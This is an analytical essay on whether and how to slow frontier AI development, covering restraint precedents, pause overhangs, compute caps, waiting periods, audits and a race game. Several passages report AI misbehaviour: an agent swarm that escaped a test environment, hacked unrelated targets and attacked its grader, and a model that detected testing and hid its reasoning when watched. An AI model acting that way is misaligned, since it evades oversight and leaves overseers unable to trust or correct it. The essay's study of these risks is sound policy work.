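Algorithms resemble encryption in that they fit in a paper or in a researcher's head, and better ones reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, two more years of progress would bring that down to about 1,100 at the slow rate and to three at the fast one. With a range this wide, it is hard to say how long control over hardware would last. A ban on large training runs might also slow the search for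 better algorithms, which itself takes chips, but Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research as well to hold progress back for more than a few months. There are still few enough people who can advance the frontier to make such restrictions conceivable, but they would help much less once AI models could do the research themselves.

A trained model is the hardest part of AI to control. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. A company that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to a rival government that no copy remained. This favours restrictions that apply before training.

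Demand makes AI very hard to hold back. Maas lists features that made it easier for a country or company to abandon a technology on its own: a long development period without profitable products, one institution in charge, and public aversion. All are absent or weak in AI, where each intermediate model brings in revenue. Grace argues that nobody would want a model they knew to be fatal, but that does little to stop companies from building one they think is probably fine.

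AI also has no single authority that can decide to hold it back. A few companies do most frontier work and the chip supply chain has chokepoints, but the companies answer to rival governments.

### Are these the right cases?

Sandberg chose his examples by hand, and a different writer could have picked others and drawn a gloomier or more hopeful conclusion. The nearest thing to a systematic collection is AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm it might do to others. This definition excludes technologies that nobody wanted. Only three cases in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* had received a proper investigation when the group last updated the list in October 2023:

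- Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments.
- Some countries have forgone nuclear power at a cost of $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the covid pandemic, but ethics boards stand in the way.

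These cases show that people can resist very large incentives, at least when measured by what society as a whole would gain. AI Impacts admits that relying on this measure is the biggest weakness of the evidence. Cheaper, cleaner power and earlier vaccines benefit everyone a little, so perhaps no single company stood to gain anything like a trillion dollars. But an AI company can charge for its product directly.

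The collection also can't give a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts at restraint. Maas has a longer list of about 160 possible cases of delay or abandonment, many of which still need analysis. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember failed arms treaties better than weapons that nobody built. That seems right, but long lists can also make restraint look more common than it is. Maas includes the early electric car, which he says lost out because Americans found petrol engines more masculine. Weak batteries could explain much of that decline, and a technology that lost for technical reasons is no evidence of whether people can hold back one that works.

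The cases studied are useful mainly for showing how restraint works. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led countries to build fewer nuclear plants. Engineers therefore got less of the practice that normally makes a technology cheaper, as it later did for solar power, and the high price discouraged further building. Limits on releasing AI models might slow development in a similar way, although a company can learn a lot from using a model privately. A taboo among a small group of climate scientists was enough to hold back geoengineering research, but it was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. AI research is probably too large and too well established for a similar taboo to take hold now.

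None of the bans in Sandberg's survey was completely effective. For most technologies, a partly effective ban is still worthwhile. Halving the number of nuclear plants, for example, roughly halves the amount of nuclear waste. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different if a single powerful system can endanger the whole world. In that case, a ban that stopped nine out of ten developers would protect people only until the tenth built such a system.

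## What would extra time be worth?

Suppose a slowdown works, and dangerous AI arrives two years later than it otherwise would have. If nobody uses those two years, people get two more years of ordinary life and then face the same danger. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three abilities that developing AI safely depends on:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop each new level of AI capability safely.
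- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back, or redirect it, when safety requires it.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the basic case for restraint is that safety progress takes time, and people will fail at any stage of AI development that needs more time than they have. This remains true even if AI models do most of the safety research, because the models need time too. But restraint achieves little without risk evaluation and safety progress. A company that can't evaluate risk doesn't know when to slow down or when it may speed up again, and waiting doesn't help if the company makes no safety progress in the meantime.

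### Time multiplied by effort

As before, total safety work is the yearly amount times the number of years. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 40%, dangerous AI is two years away, and each 500 units of safety work halves the risk. With these invented figures, a third year would make the following difference.

| Safety work per year | Risk after two years | Risk after three years | Gain from the third year |
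|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| 100 units | 30.3% | 26.4% | 3.9 points |
| 200 units | 23.0% | 17.4% | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 units | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.9 points |

Doubling the rate from 100 to 200 units makes the extra year more valuable. The extra year also increases the benefit of doubling, from a 7.3-point cut in risk over two years to a 9.0-point cut over three. In this model, slowing and steering therefore raise each other's value until safety work has removed about 63% of the original risk. After that, each lowers the other's value. Under the logarithmic returns used earlier to compare safety and capabilities spending, the two effects would add up.

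A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* similarly equates a one-year halt with all company resources on safety to two years with half of them on safety. This is a reasonable first approximation, but some work has to happen in sequence. If researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, twice as many researchers won't finish in half the time.

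A single measure can supply both time and effort. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, but the share for research that does not advance capabilities, such as safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. If the cut added one year to an expected two, such research would get 11% of the company's compute for three years instead of 4% for two, about four times as much in total.

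### One or two years, or many?

In his September 2026 call for a slowdown, Amodei compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. In the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of AI agents hacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the system that graded its performance, and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. But he thought one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he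 had in mind for the time, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), more testing, and better-run companies.

Amodei's judgment about 2023 is about laboratory work. Governments could have used a pause then to write laws or train inspectors, neither of which required better models. His reasoning can also justify putting off a pause forever, since someone in 2028 could say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to be worth studying.

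The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, wants a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. Larsen and Dean, of the same group, think one year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

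Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk has to go. If each year of work halves a 40% risk, two years bring it down to 10%, but getting to 1% takes more than five. If each year removes only a fifth of the risk, two years leave it at 26%, and getting to 1% takes more than sixteen. Nobody has measured the yearly rate, so neither side can show that its number of years is right. Even Amodei's one or two years would require more than he has proposed so far. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that his 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by about four months.

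### Time close to the danger

Extra time is worth more at some stages than at others. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses the term "critical window" for the stage when preparation does the most good, shortly before AI reaches a dangerous capability. Researchers trying to prevent misalignment could then experiment on models much like the ones they fear, using AI that is good enough to speed up the work. The best time to prepare for mass unemployment might be when the first jobs are disappearing and voters start to demand protection.

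A pause that ends before the critical window opens may add no time inside it. Suppose the window is two years away and would last six months. A six-month pause today would delay the window without lengthening it, while halving the speed of progress during the window would make it last a year. The essay therefore argues for a limit that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as a compute cap that rises slowly. It also warns against staying in the window without using the time, because thieves might steal the models or criminals might misuse them. And once researchers have learned what they can from one generation of models, they need a stronger one to study.

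It is hard to know when the window has opened, because different dangers have different windows, none has a clear start or end, and the tests that should help are becoming less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

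In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which level of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Setting the threshold early would prevent some last-minute arguments, but its usefulness would depend on how accurately tests could detect that a company had crossed it.

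In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, says companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, rules and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. This seems the best reply to the objection that an early slowdown is wasted, because inspectors and secure data centres take time to set up, regardless of how much researchers can learn from current models.

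### What builds up during a pause

During a pause, factories would keep making chips and researchers might keep improving algorithms. The resulting overhang could let developers make up much of the lost time once the pause ended. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute available for training grows at the same rate, and better algorithms triple what each chip can achieve every year (the low end of the range Barnett cites), effective compute grows 7.5-fold in a normal year. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The table shows what a one-year halt to training would achieve under these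 assumptions, ignoring the time it takes to train a new model afterwards.

| During the year | Effective compute at the end, relative to the start | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply and research both continue | 7.5 times | Almost none |
| Chip supply grows, research stops | 2.5 times | About 6.5 months |
| Research continues, chip supply stops growing | 3 times | About 5.5 months |
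| Both stop | No change | 12 months |

If only the chip supply grows during a pause, developers resume with 2.5 times as much effective compute as they had before it. Without the pause they would have had 7.5 times as much, so they are behind by a factor of three, a gap that normal progress closes in about 6.5 months. A real pause on large training runs would probably slow research without stopping it, since researchers could still run small experiments. If research continued at half its usual speed, the delay would be only about three months.

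These figures depend heavily on the growth rates. Epoch AI has also estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020. At that rate, the 6.5 months in the second row would shrink to about five.

None of these pauses leaves AI further advanced than it would have been without a pause. The danger is how quickly AI catches up afterward. In the second row, about 5.5 months of normal progress becomes available at once, so developers could jump past a critical window shorter than that. After a three-year pause with growing chip supply, they would have nearly 16 times as much compute as when they stopped. A larger overhang increases both what a company or country can gain by breaking the rules and the number of developers who can afford to exceed the limit.

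A slowdown that lets capabilities rise gradually builds up less of an overhang than a full pause. Governments could instead prevent the overhang by limiting chip production and research, as in the last row, but that would impose large costs on parts of the economy unrelated to frontier AI. The overhang also depends on what investors expect. They might order fewer chips if they thought the pause would last, or more if they knew when it would end.

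### The price of waiting

About 62 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save many of them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also mention abundant robotic labour as a possible benefit. Waiting delays any such benefits and prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as war and new biological weapons.

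People would keep the AI they already have if frontier development slowed. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. That would reduce the economic cost of a delay, but it would not help people who die waiting for a cure.

The most developed case against a long wait comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation, since people who never get superintelligence will die anyway. The paper counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If the choice is between launching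 now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

People can also wait while safety improves. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best time to launch is then

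t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

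When safety improves very slowly, waiting usually adds too little safety to be worthwhile, and when it improves quickly, a short wait is enough. Bostrom then varies the assumptions and finds that caring less about the distant future, or being more averse to risk, generally lengthens the optimal wait. Expecting life to be much better after superintelligence shortens it, and so does giving extra weight to the worst off, who tend to have less to lose.

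In a later version of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system. They make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, before the easy problems run out. In this version, the best policy is often to pause for between a few months and a few years after building AGI, before deploying it widely. In many cases it is also best to build AGI sooner.

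This is consistent with Amodei's view that time near the end is the most valuable, but it assumes that a company can keep an AGI under control while studying it. The models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. The pause comes too late if developers can't contain the system.

The formula also overstates the death rate. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 62 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.8%. The actual rate is lower because most people are decades away from old age. Using 0.8% lengthens the table's 9.4-year wait to nearly 20 years, or somewhat less after accounting for the aging of today's population.

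The largest objection is that the model leaves out future generations. Bostrom did this deliberately, to study one consideration at a time. Under his formula, if risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs AI against other threats to humanity's survival. If those threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, an invented figure, the delay grows to about 38 years. At 0.5% a year, it is about 23 years, with a launch at a risk of 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

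*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that utilitarian concern for the far future doesn't support delaying AI without further assumptions, such as that AIs replacing humanity would not be conscious in a way that matters morally, or would cause immense suffering.

Opponents of delay can also argue that a real pause would be messier than the ideal one in the models. Bostrom lists fourteen ways it could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. One with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Enforcing a pause might require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary halt could become a permanent ban, in which case the people who died waiting would have died without benefit to anyone else. Bostrom doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes, and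 he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But together with the certain loss of life during a delay, these risks put the burden on advocates of a long delay to show that safety researchers would use the time well.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But any lead is currently only a few months long.

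## Which measures would slow AI development, and by how much?

A measure slows frontier AI development only if it leaves developers with less of something they need or makes them use what they have less efficiently. Larsen and Dean point out that developers need compute for training and experiments, and people and AI models to do the work. A compute cap reduces the compute, and a waiting period keeps the newest AI models out of the research. Delaying one training run takes very little from developers if research continues in the meantime. Delaying a finished model's public release takes nothing from them, which is why ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count it as pacing.

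### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several measures would delay particular milestones. Larsen and Dean give the estimate for the cap, and Lifland gives the others.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Rapid recursive self-improvement | About a year |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
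| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The group forecasts with a computer model, which it updated in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model treats AI development as a feedback loop. Experiments and the work of humans and AI produce better algorithms, though each improvement makes the next harder to find. Better algorithms and more chips produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research. To estimate a policy's effect, the forecasters weaken one part of the loop and see how much later AI reaches each milestone. They repeat this under many assumptions and report the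 median result.

These figures could be far off. The December 2025 update moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. That shift is bigger than any delay in the table. A policy's delay is the difference between two runs of the same model, so it should change less than the forecast dates do, but it depends on the same guesses.

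More recent evidence points to a larger speedup. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated Anthropic from the inside and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### How a compute cap works

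In Larsen and Dean's example, a company without a cap spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 4% on other research. The 64% is an illustration that the available data can't confirm. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic put 6% of its research compute into safety during one week of July 2026. The proportion in the example is almost the same, since other research gets 4 of the 68 percentage points spent on research. But Anthropic's figure leaves out the compute that serves customers, so it doesn't show what share of all compute goes to capabilities research.

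A 15% cap would cut the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.3. Research wouldn't become 4.3 times slower, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. Suppose a developer with 3.5 times as much compute does research 1.9 times as fast, a figure from one comparison of American and Chinese companies. Since 3.5 to the power 0.51 is 1.9, speed rises with roughly the square root of compute:

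speed under the cap = √(15/64) ≈ 48% of normal

So the cap roughly halves the speed of research. At the growth rates in the example of a one-year pause, 2.5-fold a year for chips and threefold for algorithms, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If rapid self-improvement is two years away at that rate, developers need about 56 times as much effective compute as they have now. With research at half speed, algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year (√3), effective compute grows 4.3-fold, and reaching that level takes 2.75 years instead of two.

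The cap would delay AI development by nine months, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of one year, and smaller training runs would lengthen that. But the result depends on how much of their compute companies already use for capabilities research. If the share is actually 30%, the same cap would cause a delay of only about four and a half months.

A cap also changes the logarithmic comparison between slowing and steering, in which discouraging 1% of capabilities research counted for only 0.01. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% counts for ln(64/15), or 1.45, if the whole industry does it. That is somewhat generous, because the formula assumed that a cut in research delays dangerous AI proportionally. With the speed of progress only halving, the cap counts for about 0.7, the same as doubling all safety research.

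A $9 million donation to a safety field that already spends $100 million was worth 0.086. A $9 million campaign would match that if it had a 12% chance of winning an industry-wide cap. For someone who is only 60% sure that slowing AI helps, the campaign would need about a 61% chance. That requirement is demanding, but far less so than the ratio of more than a thousand to one that made slowing look hopeless.

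### A cap is also steering

Cutting capabilities research frees compute for other uses. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls to 19% of compute, while customers get 51% and other research gets 11%. If all of that other research is safety research, its increase from 4% adds ln(11/4), or 1.0, in the logarithmic formula. The slowdown adds about 0.6. By this measure, more of the benefit comes from steering AI research than from slowing it, although people usually describe the proposal as a way to slow AI.

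A cap alone doesn't guarantee safety research, since a company could give all the freed compute to its customers. Lifland and colleagues would therefore also set a minimum for safety research. Auditors would then have to decide what counts as safety research, which is often unclear. The rule that companies must publish this work avoids this problem, because a company has little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research if its rivals will read the code and results.

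### Logging, classification and audit

A cap needs some way of finding out how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean propose what they call verified compute allocation disclosures:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip, for how long and with what code and data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI models and people sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else.
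3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The hardest part is deciding which jobs count as capabilities research. Under the proposal, any job that improves capabilities at all counts, even if it also improves safety. That includes generating training data, and serving customers if the company later trains on the conversations. The definition is deliberately broad, but many cases are still borderline.

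Executives might lie in such disclosures, or staff might hide work from them. Even if nobody lies, people who want to stay under a cap will tend to put doubtful cases in whichever category helps them do so. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but think extra auditing could bring the error down to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%. Its research would then run at 57% of normal speed instead of 48%, so the cap would still achieve most of its effect.

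They also want false reports to carry a legal penalty. Companies could first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports. Even weak auditing might then help, because a chief executive who has to sign the figures will want to know whether they are true.

### Reallocating only after a warning

The Institute for Progress (IFP) also proposes giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, but only after they cross a threshold set in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write guidelines on unacceptable levels of risk, how closely people must supervise automated research, and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. Some of the freed resources could go to strengthening society's defences.

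IFP does not argue that current automation justifies these measures, and it says that a paced version of automated research could still improve AI much faster than today. Its proposal is therefore closer to steering than the 15% cap is. It causes no delay until someone finds that a company has crossed the threshold, and the delay after that depends on how strong the incentives are. If automated research turns out to be slow or harmless, nobody loses anything. A threshold might also help people who disagree about the future agree on a policy, because those who expect no acceleration can accept a rule that they think will never apply.

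However, the warning may come late. METR needed special access to measure the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, how much research they delegate to AI and how their internal models compare with public ones, but it opposes requiring this by law. A threshold is hard to enforce if the companies nearest to it can withhold those figures. The 15% cap doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger in time, though its drawbacks apply even if there is no danger.

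### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

A waiting period delays the help that each new model gives to research, without restricting the company's chips. The effect of this delay depends on how much of the research AI does. Infobae reports that Claude has led 26% of the AI research and development work at Anthropic since August 2026 and has had some part in more than 90% of it.

During the wait, researchers still have the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. Suppose each new model takes six months of work at today's speed, each one makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and a company has to wait 2.5 months before using it for research. With these invented figures, the company would finish its models in the following months, counting from today:

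| Model | Finished without the wait | Finished with the wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | None |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 0.8 months |
| 3 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 1.7 months |
| 4 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 2.5 months |
| 5 | 15.6 | 18.7 | 3.1 months |
| 6 | 16.4 | 20.1 | 3.7 months |

A waiting period causes a small delay at first, but the delay grows because each model arrives late and then has to wait as well. By the sixth model, the delay is longer than the waiting period. The AI Futures Project's estimates follow the same pattern: a wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by about two months and the later milestone by 3.5 to 5 months. A waiting period therefore works best when AI is improving quickly, which is when advocates of a slowdown most want one.

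Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Amodei's proposed wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might improve its models in steps too small to count. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, and Lifland wants a longer wait. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months, which would be three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's figure.

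Making developers wait before they use a new model in AI research has benefits besides slowing development. Testers get time to examine each model before it helps build its successor. Lifland and colleagues also note that the wait postpones the point at which an AI could sabotage the research, or pass its own goals to the next model in place of the ones people intended.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this measure as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself where capabilities research ends and safety research begins. A compute cap has the same classification problem, but here auditors would have to classify what people ask the model to do as well as what runs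 on the chips.

### Delaying a training run

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

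The AI Futures Project estimates that making a company wait six weeks to start a training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that the project's model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is small because algorithms and the chip supply keep improving during the wait. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, it rises by about 26% in six weeks, so the company can train a better AI model than if it had started in November.

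Both judgments can be right, because Amodei was describing how the delay hurts a company's ability to compete and Lifland was describing how it affects when dangerous AI arrives. The value of the delay also depends on what Anthropic does with it. If six weeks of work makes the model much harder to steal, the delay improves safety with almost no slowdown. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which might matter more than the six weeks.

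Nobody outside Anthropic saw the run's original date, as the blog Tech Trenches complains, and nobody outside will see the run begin. Even so, the blog's view is that Anthropic moved something. The company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. This gives some support to putting compute figures in financial reports.

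### Holding a model back until it passes

Governments could also require evidence that a model is safe before a company trains it, uses it internally or releases it. A rule that covers training and internal use as well as release can slow development a great deal, but nobody can say in advance by how much. The delay is close to zero if a model passes easily and could last years if nobody can produce the evidence.

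Lifland and colleagues think a limit on risk would be the ideal system in principle. Licensed assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require every company to keep its existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or permanent disaster, below 1% a month. That would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year. The advantage is that a company could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety.

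Good evidence is hard to get, however. Suppose assessors are 80% confident that a model is safe and the rule requires 99%. To go from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1, they need evidence that is about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Good behaviour in tests can't provide that for a model like OpenAI's Astra, which often recognised that it was being tested.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, mainly because the alternative is to trust the companies, but expects constant disputes over the decisions and prefers compute caps for now. That preference seems reasonable, because safety assessors have to predict what a new kind of system will do, while auditors measure how compute has already been used, though they can make mistakes.

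### What better algorithms do to limits on compute

Laws often regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which is 10^26 operations in SB 53. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that relying on the threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25. With algorithms improving threefold a year, developers would offset that tenfold reduction in about two years, or in about seven months at sixtyfold a year, the top of Barnett's range.

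OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Both more computing chips and better algorithms lower the loss, so the limits would cover progress from either. Companies would agree on a series of limits and would not go past each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's openness but pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The following figures for OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, illustrate the problem. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

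| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. A limit on pretraining could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores if the training tasks are badly designed. Loss may matter more in future than it did for these models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing almost no progress in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, followed by a large improvement by GPT-6.2. IT之家 reports that Kaplan would rather combine several tools, including tests of finished models, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before a new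 model helps build its successor.

A cap on a company's total research compute is less vulnerable to better algorithms than a threshold for single training runs, because it also restricts the experiments that produce them. Some algorithms are only worth using in large training runs. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives the invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a very large one. A developer limited to small runs would miss most of that gain. But in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson thinks the effect would probably do little to stop AI from improving itself through better algorithms alone.

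Slowing the growth of compute, for instance by limiting chip production, would have a more lasting effect than a one-time cut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving compute's growth rate also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. If that length now doubles every seven months, it would double every fourteen. The model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows, so it excludes the runaway self-improvement that a slowdown is mainly meant to prevent.

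A fixed 15% cap would lose its effect over time because the company's total compute would keep growing and its algorithms would keep improving, though at half speed. If the company cut its training compute by the same factor of 4.3 as its research compute, it would return to its old level of effective compute in about a year, or in six months if algorithms normally improve sixtyfold a year. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government regularly measure capabilities and adjust the required shares. At the slower rate of algorithmic progress, the cap would have to fall to about 3.5% after one year to keep effective compute at its level when the cap began.

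## How do competition and investors' money affect a company's ability to slow down?

A compute cap or a waiting period costs a company much less if its rivals accept it too. Suppose two companies, A and B, would each earn $10 billion next year if they moved at the same speed, whether fast or slow. If only one of them races, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $2 billion, because customers, investors and researchers leave a company that falls behind. Racing also adds to the chance of a disaster that would hurt both. Say that each company that races costs both of them $2 billion in expected damage. With these invented figures, the companies end up with the following amounts, in billions of dollars:

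| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A races | A 12, B 0 | A 6, B 6 |

If B slows down, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 6, when each would have got 10 if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

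The next table gives A's results if executives come to expect more damage, or if a government penalises racing.

| | Damage of 2 | Damage of 5 | Damage of 2, penalty of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A races | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Only B races | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Both race | 6 | 0 | −1 |

If each company that races causes $5 billion of damage to both, A does best by copying B, as in the middle range of Grace's games. The same is true of any damage between $4 billion and $8 billion. Below that range A races whatever B does, and above it A slows down whatever B does.

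In the middle range, the outcome depends on whether each company trusts the other to slow down. With damage of $5 billion, A should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that B will. The two companies may therefore need only inspectors who can confirm that B has slowed.

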